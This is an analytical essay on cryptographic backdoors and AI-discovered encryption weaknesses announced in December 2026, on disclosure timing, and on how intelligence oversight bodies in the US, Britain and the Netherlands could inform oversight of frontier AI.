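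NIST's advisory board asked seven outside experts to review how the standard was developed. They included Ron Rivest, an inventor of the RSA cipher, and Edward Felten, later a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. In their 2014 report, they concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary. NIST dropped Dual_EC from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015. Also in 2015, Michael Wertheimer, who had been the NSA's director of research, called the agency's continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 "regrettable", but he did not admit to a back door.

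### The Juniper case

A break-in at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, is the best evidence that Dual_EC did harm. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC with a value of Q that Juniper had chosen. A second generator was supposed to conceal Dual_EC's output, but a programming error left it exposed.

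In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, presumably because they knew the new Q's relation to P. They could then decrypt customers' private connections through the firewalls just by recording the traffic. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed government was responsible. The NSA had told Senator Wyden's staff that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

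The design already had a place for a master key, so the intruders could substitute their own without knowing the NSA's secret number. An agency that weakens a product can keep its own key secret and still leave customers open to another government, as the interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges did in Greece. No public account establishes whose traffic the intruders read.

Dual_EC also made people doubt work that was probably sound. The NSA had supplied the seeds, or starting values, for the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that much of the internet still uses. Cryptographers suspected a back door in them partly because of what the agency had done with Dual_EC (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In October 2026 Anthropic researchers worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number function started with the computer's clock in 1997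 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he confirmed this by re-running the procedure, although one of the rules for accepting a seed is still unexplained. A short note published with the curves could have settled most of these doubts 26 years earlier.

### The announcements of December 2026

Unlike the earlier weaknesses, those announced in December 2026 are not known to have been planted. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of systems that hold sensitive government information to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the press release, which attributed part of the urgency to "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

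In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster.

On Thursday, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery.

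In a joint statement with OpenAI on Saturday, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". Both companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and gave no date for publishing any of this. They said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public.

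The official descriptions differ slightly. The companies and Whitehouse ruled out an immediate threat, while the American agencies ruled out one that was both immediate and widespread. Read literally, the American wording allows for an immediate threat to a few targets. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but readers who don't know the finding can't tell whether it is.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. But the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. A hospital or bank that has seen none of the evidence has to decide which timetable to follow.

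### What outsiders can check

Outsiders first looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the guidance's treatment of different algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger curve might be safe for a while. He reasoned that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies had announced no corresponding advance in quantum hardware.

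If he is right about the curves, the finding concerns the same mathematical problem that protected the secret number in Dual_EC. But he was interpreting hints, and other people with good contacts gave different accounts:

| Person | Position | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matthew Prince | Chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Had a briefing; assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected |
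| Bruce Schneier | Cryptographer | Heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was "broken" |
| Rob Joyce | Former NSA official | People were reading too much into the advisories |

The accounts collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) are less informative than they look. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) records that Prince soon retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken when an attack is faster than trying every key, even if it is too slow to use, so Schneier's source could be right and the practical danger small.

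NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, so it would be the natural body to settle the matter. On 3 December it expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring older ones. According to Soghoian, that confidence appears to rest on NIST's assessment of research Anthropic published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new standards, not on the secret findings. The outside review of Dual_EC had urged NIST to form its own judgement of what the NSA told it. In December the public could not tell whether NIST had seen enough to do that.

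Anthropic had published other results a few months before. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and an improved attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so delaying publication would not have protected anyone.

Some cryptographic attacks are easier to verify than others. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, a researcher with a complete attack on HAWK can send over the code, and anyone can test whether it recovers keys. For a subtler speed-up, like the one against AES, even a machine-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders cannot begin either check on the December findings.

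Outsiders also can't establish whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse's word "new" suggests that the NCSC did not, but he was relying partly on what the Americans had told his agency. The companies could at least show when they wrote their research papers if each published a hash of its paper, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the contents. Once the paper appeared, anyone could confirm that the company had written it by the date it published the hash.

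### How ordinary disclosure sets a date

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, sets a deadline, and keeps the details secret while they work. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install a fix that arrives on time. The deadline protects users from a company that would rather keep the flaw quiet than pay to repair it.

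This method has worked for cryptography as well as software:

- In February 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, showed that the SHA-1 hash function was unsafe by publishing two different documents with the same fingerprint. They said they would release their code after 90 days. Anyone could check the result at once, without being able to repeat it cheaply.
- The same month, Czech researchers told the chipmaker Infineon about a flaw called ROCA in the way its chips made RSA keys. They announced it in October with a tool for testing keys, and presented the full method about two weeks later. Estonia had to update or block some 760,000 identity cards.

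The December findings are a harder case than ROCA, where one company had made the faulty component. If a mathematical weakness affects a standard cipher, there is no single manufacturer to notify and no small patch. Every browser, server, bank card and car that uses the cipher may need a replacement for it, and some old devices can't be updated. GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, can also do little about the problem, because it can distribute patches only where they exist.

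A 90-day deadline would probably be too short. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, carried by Geo News, 2026), Anthropic had paused its code-breaking research by October. If it reported its finding that month, the 90 days would end in January 2027, before even Anthropic expects to finish replacing its own systems.

That is an argument for a later date, and perhaps for separate dates for naming the affected algorithm and publishing the method. Naming the algorithm would help administrators decide what to replace first. It would also show rival researchers where to look, which is a real drawback, though Valsorda's inference was public within hours of the NSA's advisory and attackers can read it too. The method could stay secret for much longer. The ROCA researchers left a couple of weeks between the two disclosures, and here the gap could reasonably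 be a year or more.

Waiting also harms people, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have the method. A later migration won't protect messages they have already collected. Rushing the migration also carries risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because the replacement algorithms are relatively new, and Soghoian feared that a panicked upgrade would cause outages. Both dangers are easier to manage if the people doing the migration know which systems are urgent.

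### The NSA's proposed first look

The same Reuters report suggests that the secrecy may extend to future research. Two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in June, when it agreed to a request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 although nobody had said what would happen if it refused.

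Sam Altman said the government should decide "who sees what when" because it has such a strong interest in encryption. The joint statement his company signed is less supportive of restrictions. In it, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and say that people come to trust a cipher through repeated attempts to break it.

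There is a case for involving the NSA, because its cryptographers can judge a finding quickly and it has to protect the government's own systems. Some results could do great damage if a company published them carelessly. But one of Reuters' sources warned that a clearance rule could keep foreign researchers from reading their own work, and such a rule would not bind laboratories in China. One of the sources put the pause at Anthropic at nearly two months. By some estimates, Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones, so a pause that long could use up much of the time defenders had gained.

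The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both breaks and protects codes. While a weakness stays secret, defenders have time to replace the affected cipher, and the NSA has time to exploit the weakness against foreign targets. Nobody has reported that it is doing so with the December findings. The White House has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several departments weigh disclosing a flaw against using it and each year reconsider any decision to withhold it. The published rules allow exceptions for agreements with private companies, and the NSA runs the process's secretariat. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the process in their statement.

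### The three cases compared

| | Crypto AG | Dual_EC | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the weakness | The machines' secret owners arranged it | The NSA chose the points, and leaked memos point to intent | It was always in the mathematics; AI models found it |
| Purpose of the secrecy | To read customers' messages | Probably to read encrypted traffic | According to the companies, to give defenders time |
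| Who knew | The CIA, the BND, a few managers and some allied services | The NSA; RSA denies knowing | Both companies, US and British agencies, and some briefed firms |
| Who was left exposed | Mostly foreign governments | Anyone using affected products, including Americans | Anyone still using the affected cryptography, including the governments that know |
| End date | None; leaks ended it after 50 years | None; it lasted six years beyond the public warning | None announced |

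The difference in purpose matters most. The CIA and the BND needed Crypto AG's customers to keep buying weak machines, and a warning would have ended the operation. In December 2026 the agencies and companies publicly urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, which would make little sense if their main aim were to preserve the weakness. The agencies and companies also depend on the same encryption, so they have their own reasons to want it replaced.

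Even a well-intentioned delay could continue indefinitely, because some organisations will still be using the old ciphers each year, and an official who wants to delay publication can always point to them. The government could prevent this by setting one date for naming the affected algorithms and another for publishing the methods, and by explaining publicly if it postpones either. The first half of 2027 would be a sensible time to name the algorithms, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have protected themselves by then, and the risk of continued silence would fall mainly on people who have not been told what to fix.

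## Which oversight bodies have worked inside secrecy

Only a few officials and company researchers can judge how long the cryptographic findings of December 2026 should stay secret. Several countries have overseers who read secret files and make this kind of judgement about intelligence agencies. Four questions help to show which of them do it well:

- Do they learn of a programme without waiting for a complaint or a leak?
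- Can they understand it?
- Can they stop it?
- Can they tell the public?

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways legislators supervise agencies. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, through hearings, audits and inspections. With fire alarms, they give citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and complain, then step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought members of Congress had good reason to prefer alarms. Patrols take time to examine conduct nobody minds and can still miss violations that hurt voters. With alarms, the people who have been hurt do the searching, and legislators get credit for helping them.

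Fire-alarm oversight needs someone who knows about the problem, objects to it and is free to speak. A farmer who loses a subsidy can phone his senator. Customers whose call records went to the NSA under Section 215 did not know, and the phone companies knew but were under orders to keep quiet. A software maintainer whom officials left off a list of trusted partners may never learn that it exists. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines whether legislators learn enough from oversight to control the officials they rely on. Legislators need some reason to believe the person raising the alarm, and that is hard when they can't read the evidence. Secret programmes therefore depend on police-patrol oversight much more than ordinary ones do.

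### The US intelligence committees

After the Church Committee's investigation, the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House created its own in 1977. By law, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, so in principle they should learn of programmes without having to ask.

The law makes an exception for covert action, secret operations to influence events abroad. In extraordinary circumstances the president may brief only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for this restriction, reconsider it within 180 days, and tell the other committee members in general terms that the operation exists, so they know that details are being withheld from them.

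The Bush administration used similarly small briefings for its warrantless wiretapping, although that was intelligence collection, not covert action. After one in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, said in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". He could not evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter. The programme continued, and the administration could later point out that it had briefed congressional leaders.

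Even full committees have trouble with the second question. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that their weaknesses come largely from Congress's rules and incentives. Intelligence is hard to learn outside the job, yet House rules generally limit members to serving on the committee for four of any six terms. The Senate dropped its own limit in 2004. Zegart found far fewer long-serving members on the intelligence committees than on committees such as armed services. Voters seldom reward the work, because members can't describe it and it brings little money to their districts. Few interest groups follow it closely enough to help. The appropriations committees also control most of the money, so an agency that dislikes the intelligence committee's conditions can seek support from them instead.

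The Senate committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme is the best argument against dismissing these bodies. Its staff read millions of pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages, concluding that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how brutal and how useful its methods were. The committee published a summary of roughly 500 pages in December 2014. But its inquiry began only after the New York Times revealed in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations, and the programme had ended before the public could read the findings. With a press report to prompt it, several years and persistent staff, the committee was able to understand a secret programme and tell the public about it, but it didn't stop the programme.

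Oversight of frontier AI is also split among committees. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls, and other committees oversee CAISI and the national cyber director. A member could learn a lot about one part of the review framework without seeing how officials combine it with the others.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general can start an investigation without a complaint and demand documents from contractors, but usually can't order anyone to stop.

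One of the most useful cases for AI is an audit of the FBI's dealings with phone companies. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. Fine's staff discovered a practice that Congress had not known to ask about. FBI employees had sent three phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", often citing emergencies that did not exist and promising subpoenas that nobody had requested. A second report, in 2010, described phone company employees working inside FBI offices and handing over records in response to requests made aloud or even on sticky notes.

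Fine's office passed three of the four tests. It found an informal arrangement between companies and a security agency, understood it and published the details. The FBI stopped using the letters. Congress had ordered the review in advance, so it did not depend on the phone companies' customers noticing anything.

The NSA's inspector general did worse with the warrantless wiretapping because officials did not tell him about it until August 2002, ten months after it began. Even an inspector with a right to see every file can't request files on a program he doesn't know exists.

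Inspectors also need job security. On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. A president who gives Congress notice and reasons can therefore remove any inspector in a month, and the dismissed inspectors' successors know this when they decide what to investigate.

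The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the NSA have inspectors general, but the Executive Office of the President, which includes the national cyber director's office, does not. If CAISSI's senior officials move to the White House, the Commerce inspector general probably won't have jurisdiction over their work there.

### Britain's judicial commissioners

In Britain, when a minister or senior police officer approves an intrusive form of surveillance, a judicial commissioner must usually agree before it can begin. The commissioners also review notices like the one Apple received. They work in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whose inspectors later check how agencies used the powers. The office carried out 393 inspections in 2024.

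The table, compiled from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), covers the main kinds of request for which the office counts refusals.

| Request, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hack a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Carry out intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 0 |
| Hold large sets of personal data | 159 | 1 |
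| Keep legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Intercept, hack or acquire communications data in bulk | 80 | 0 |
| Examine bulk material for a target, or identify a journalist's source | 222 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

The commissioners thus refused about 0.2% of these requests. They also asked agencies for clarification in 93 cases, and approved most of those once the agency had explained or revised its application. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes the low number of refusals as consistent with earlier years.

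By law, every warrant goes to the commissioners, so they learn about most operations without a tip-off. They can get technical help from a panel of experts from universities, industry and government, whose members joined inspections at MI5 and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The commissioner also oversees GCHQ's decisions about whether to disclose flaws it finds in technology. In the American version of that process, the NSA runs the secretariat.

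Agencies have still withheld information from oversight bodies. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the refusal and received the documents in September 2024.

The case of Agent X, a neo-Nazi informer for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was much worse. His former partner accused him of abuse. An MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that the man was an informer, but MI5 then maintained in sworn evidence that it had never confirmed or denied that he was an informer (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). It twice gave the commissioner's office the same false assurance.

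IPCO had access to the files when it inspected the handling of Agent X in 2022, and it found significant failings, but not this one. The truth emerged because the journalist had his own evidence of what the officer had told him and could contradict MI5. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) quotes Leveson as saying that failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

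MI5's penalty for misleading its overseer was mostly embarrassment. It apologised and compensated the woman, and the government promised tighter oversight. According to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026), the High Court decided on 3 November that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt proceedings.

IPCO can at least embarrass the agencies it oversees. Its report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted material. It also described intelligence errors that led to innocent people being stopped at ports and airports. But IPCO evidently couldn't get the underlying problems fixed quickly, since it had raised them several years earlier, as Martin (2026) notes in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data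 storage devices*. GCHQ says it has now acted on all the recommendations.

Its independence is also limited. The prime minister, after consulting the office, decides whether to remove anything from its annual report before publication. The home secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, also sets the office's budget, and cut it by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025–26 while the office's work was growing.

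### The Dutch review board

The Netherlands has a smaller body with a similar job, known by its Dutch initials, TIB. When the interior or defence minister approves an intrusive operation, the TIB decides whether the approval was lawful. If it wasn't, the agency may not go ahead. In an emergency the agency can start before the TIB rules, but must destroy what it collected if the TIB rules against it.

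Two of the TIB's three members have long experience in the judiciary, and the third is a technical expert. They ask whether an operation is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the request meets the formal rules. According to its annual report, the TIB decided 4,615 requests in 2025 and found 206 of them (4.5%) unlawful. Nearly 70% of the rejected requests passed after revision, often with a narrower target. That left 1.3% of all requests rejected, or about one a week.

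The board's technical member seems to matter. In one case the board rejected a hacking request because military intelligence had left out technical risks the board already knew about. A panel without technical expertise might well have approved it.

The board also works quickly. With 17 staff and a budget of €2.15 million, it handled about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's approval. Officials have up to 30 days to review a frontier model, so speed alone is a poor reason to exclude independent reviewers.

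Since July 2024 ministers have been able to appeal the board's decisions on certain cyber operations to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The first appeal succeeded because the board had relied on incorrect facts. The board now writes longer decisions to withstand appeals, which has slowed some cases. In another case, the board expected to have to reject a long-running operation under the new law, so it suggested that the agency reapply under the old one and then approved the new request. This may have been sensible, since the operation would otherwise have stopped during an appeal, but it also shows how a reviewer who deals with the same agencies every week can start helping them to succeed.

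For two years the board has warned in its public reports that intercepting internet cables yields too little intelligence for how intrusive it is. A secret annex gives parliament's intelligence committee more detail on another subject. In May 2026 Van Houwelingen, an opposition member of parliament, quoted the warning to the interior minister and asked what the minister would do about it (*Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)*, 2026). Van Houwelingen could question the minister about a secret programme because the board had published its warning.

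| Overseer | Learns unprompted | Understands | Can stop it | Can tell the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US intelligence committees | Usually, but sometimes only through a few leaders | With experienced staff and enough time | Through laws and budgets, slowly | Rarely, and often after a fight over secrecy |
| US inspectors general | Yes, if they know where to look | Usually | No | Often, with redactions |
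| UK judicial commissioners | Yes, for warrants; otherwise they rely on candour | Yes, with expert advice | Yes, before most intrusive operations start | Yes, after government review |
| Dutch board | Yes, for the powers it reviews | Yes, with a technical member | Yes, subject to some appeals | Yes, with a secret annex |

### What a high approval rate can mean

A refusal rate of 0.2% could mean that judges rubber-stamp whatever they receive, as critics often conclude, but it isn't enough to establish whether they do.

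Suppose an agency submits 1,000 requests and the reviewers approve 980. The agency's lawyers may have weeded out nearly all the bad requests beforehand, leaving 20, and the reviewers caught them all. Or the agency may have submitted 200 bad requests and the reviewers caught only 20. The approval rate is 98% either way, but in the second case 180 unlawful operations go ahead.

The Dutch figures offer some evidence that the quality of applications affects how many are rejected. The board found that more than a quarter of the civilian agency's rejected requests in 2025 failed because of avoidable mistakes, such as missing information. It attributed this partly to the agency's decision to do less internal legal checking. The rejection rate rose because applicants had become less careful, though the board also objected on principle to some requests, including many aimed at people who were not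 themselves suspects.

Comparing the British and Dutch rates directly would be misleading, because the two bodies apply different laws to different kinds of request. British commissioners can also ask for changes before deciding, so a request that the Dutch board would record as unlawful and later approve might appear in Britain only as an approval. If all 93 clarifications concerned requests in the table and counted as initial rejections, the British rate would rise from 0.2% to about 1.5%.

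What happens before and after a decision is better evidence of effective oversight than the approval rate. Overseers can publish how many requests they changed and why, and inspectors can check whether approved operations matched their descriptions. America's surveillance court approved the phone-records programme for years based on inaccurate descriptions, which no approval rate would have revealed. A second panel could also decide a random sample of old requests without knowing the first panel's decisions. If the two panels often disagreed, the first was probably missing something.

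An AI review that approved every model would raise the same doubt. The number of models that officials delayed, or for which they requested stronger safeguards, would be more informative than the number they approved.

### Which whistleblowers the law protects

An employee can raise an alarm when nobody outside knows enough to do so. US law gives people who do secret work several channels for reporting concerns, but their legal protection depends on whom they work for and what they report.

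An employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. A separate law forbids retaliation against intelligence employees and, since 2018, against contractors' staff. They generally have to seek a remedy from inspectors general and the executive branch and can't take a retaliation claim to court. Employees of other Pentagon contractors must first complain to the inspector general but can eventually sue.

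The weak point in this process is the agency's head, who can withhold a complaint from Congress. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to the congressional intelligence committees within the seven days set by law. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. They demanded the complaint and received it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

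Staff at AI companies have less protection. A cleared engineer on a Pentagon project can use the contractor channels to report lawbreaking or a danger connected with the contract. But submitting a model under the voluntary review framework doesn't necessarily make a company a government contractor, so the contractor laws probably wouldn't cover an employee who reported that officials had threatened the company or approved a model that testers thought unsafe. Whistleblower laws also mostly protect people who report violations, and much of this conduct might not be illegal.

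California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That protection would not cover an independent contractor, or a salesperson who learned that a customer had received a model early as a favour.

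The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Obernolte and Lieu sponsored a version in the House. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about violations of the law, security lapses that could let someone steal a model, or failure to address a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay if they faced retaliation, and employers could not use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights.

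Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026, and, like the FRONTIER Act, it will expire with the current Congress unless members act first. The bill would be most helpful to people who work with unpublished but unclassified information, because they currently have to guess whether they will lose their jobs for disclosing it. It would help less with classified work, since an employee would still have to find a recipient cleared to hear the details.

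### Public rules and cleared auditors

Proposals for overseeing frontier AI mostly combine methods that governments have tried elsewhere. The least demanding is Neil Chilson's idea of publishing how the review programme works while classifying the benchmark. Section 702 is a working precedent, since its text and redacted versions of its targeting rules are public while the targets remain secret. The best objection is that officials can hide a surprising interpretation behind an ordinary word, as they did with "relevant" in Section 215. "State-of-the-art" in the leaked definition of a covered model is just as open to interpretation. Publishing the rules would therefore achieve little unless officials also published how their lawyers interpret them.

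Independent auditors with security clearances could check the part that stays classified. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers send the government a risk assessment before a large training run and that outside assessors examine it. Eventually, the run might also need regulators' approval. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models that companies use internally, a gap in the American framework. It proposes that before internal use begins, developers tell cleared staff and government agencies what the model can do and how they control it. Two internal bodies would supervise that use.

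The closest precedent is the British technology panel, whose outside experts join inspections of the intelligence agencies. The Skipjack reviewers also had access to classified material, but only for one short project.

Capture is the most serious objection. An agency that grants clearances can choose sympathetic reviewers and withdraw access from difficult ones. Few people know both frontier AI and intelligence work, and many of them have worked for a lab or an agency, or hope to. After reading the secret evidence, they may also come to share the agency's assumptions, and outside critics can't easily change their minds. It would help if a different body granted clearances for fixed terms and auditors had the right to publish an unclassified dissent, but such a small field will still produce friendly auditors.

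Each additional auditor also increases the risk of leaks, because a spy could bribe or hack them. The added risk would be smaller if auditors examined models and test results in the agency's own secure rooms, without taking copies. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might disclose more in exchange for energy and better security from the government, but this would create another private bargain for someone to oversee.

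In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) favours competing private certifiers, which the government would authorise and supervise. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Financial auditors are the nearest precedent, and their history suggests the main objection, that companies may shop around for a lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business. His certifiers would examine companies, though, so someone else would have to examine the government's side of a partnership.

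Belfield also describes a check that would show an auditor whether a chip is in use without revealing what work it is doing. The auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The obvious model is international nuclear inspectors, who verify that countries have not diverted declared material. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his approach much less compelling.

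### Reports, expiry dates and access records

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would make reports to Congress mandatory, as they already are for covert action. The president must approve each covert operation in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, so an official can't later claim that nobody authorised it.

Executive officials usually object that Congress leaks, and they have some evidence. James Wolfe, a former security director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, admitted in 2018 that he had lied to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. But officials leak too, and the British tribunal inferred that the government itself had authorised press briefings about the Apple notice. The more persuasive objection is that reports often reach too few people, as the classified summary about Section 215 did in 2011, or go to people who don't read them. Reports would be harder to hide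 or overlook if they went to every member of the relevant committees and the number sent were made public.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also expire, though officials could renew some of them. Dutch ministers' approvals similarly expire, normally after three months, and the board reviews each extension. But renewal can become routine, and some Dutch operations have continued for years. Section 702 collection also continued after the law lapsed. The voluntary framework doesn't depend on an act of Congress that could expire, so to set an end date, Congress would have to put a time limit on its funding or first write the framework into law.

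California's SB 53 already provides for delayed publication, through yearly summaries of incident reports. The Dutch board's public report and secret annex are a good precedent. But AI may change faster than reports come out. IPCO's report on 2023 was published in May 2025, and with a similar delay, readers would learn about models that were no longer in use. Agencies can also miss deadlines, as the intelligence director's office did with the surveillance court's March ruling. Automatic publication would work better, with delays allowed only if a named official gave written reasons and a new date.

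A standing record of who received early access would make lawsuits like Protect Democracy's less necessary. Under European financial law, a listed company must keep a similar record of everyone with inside information, including when and why they received it, and give it to the regulator on request. The regulator can use it to investigate suspicious trading without publishing the names.

Whoever kept such a list of trusted partners would have to protect it from theft. The list could also mislead overseers, who can't detect favouritism among successful applicants if nobody records the organisations that officials turned down or those that never had a chance to apply. The record would therefore need to include each rejection, the reasons for it and the official responsible. An overseer outside the White House should hold a copy, because the national cyber director's office helps choose the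 partners and has no inspector general of its own.
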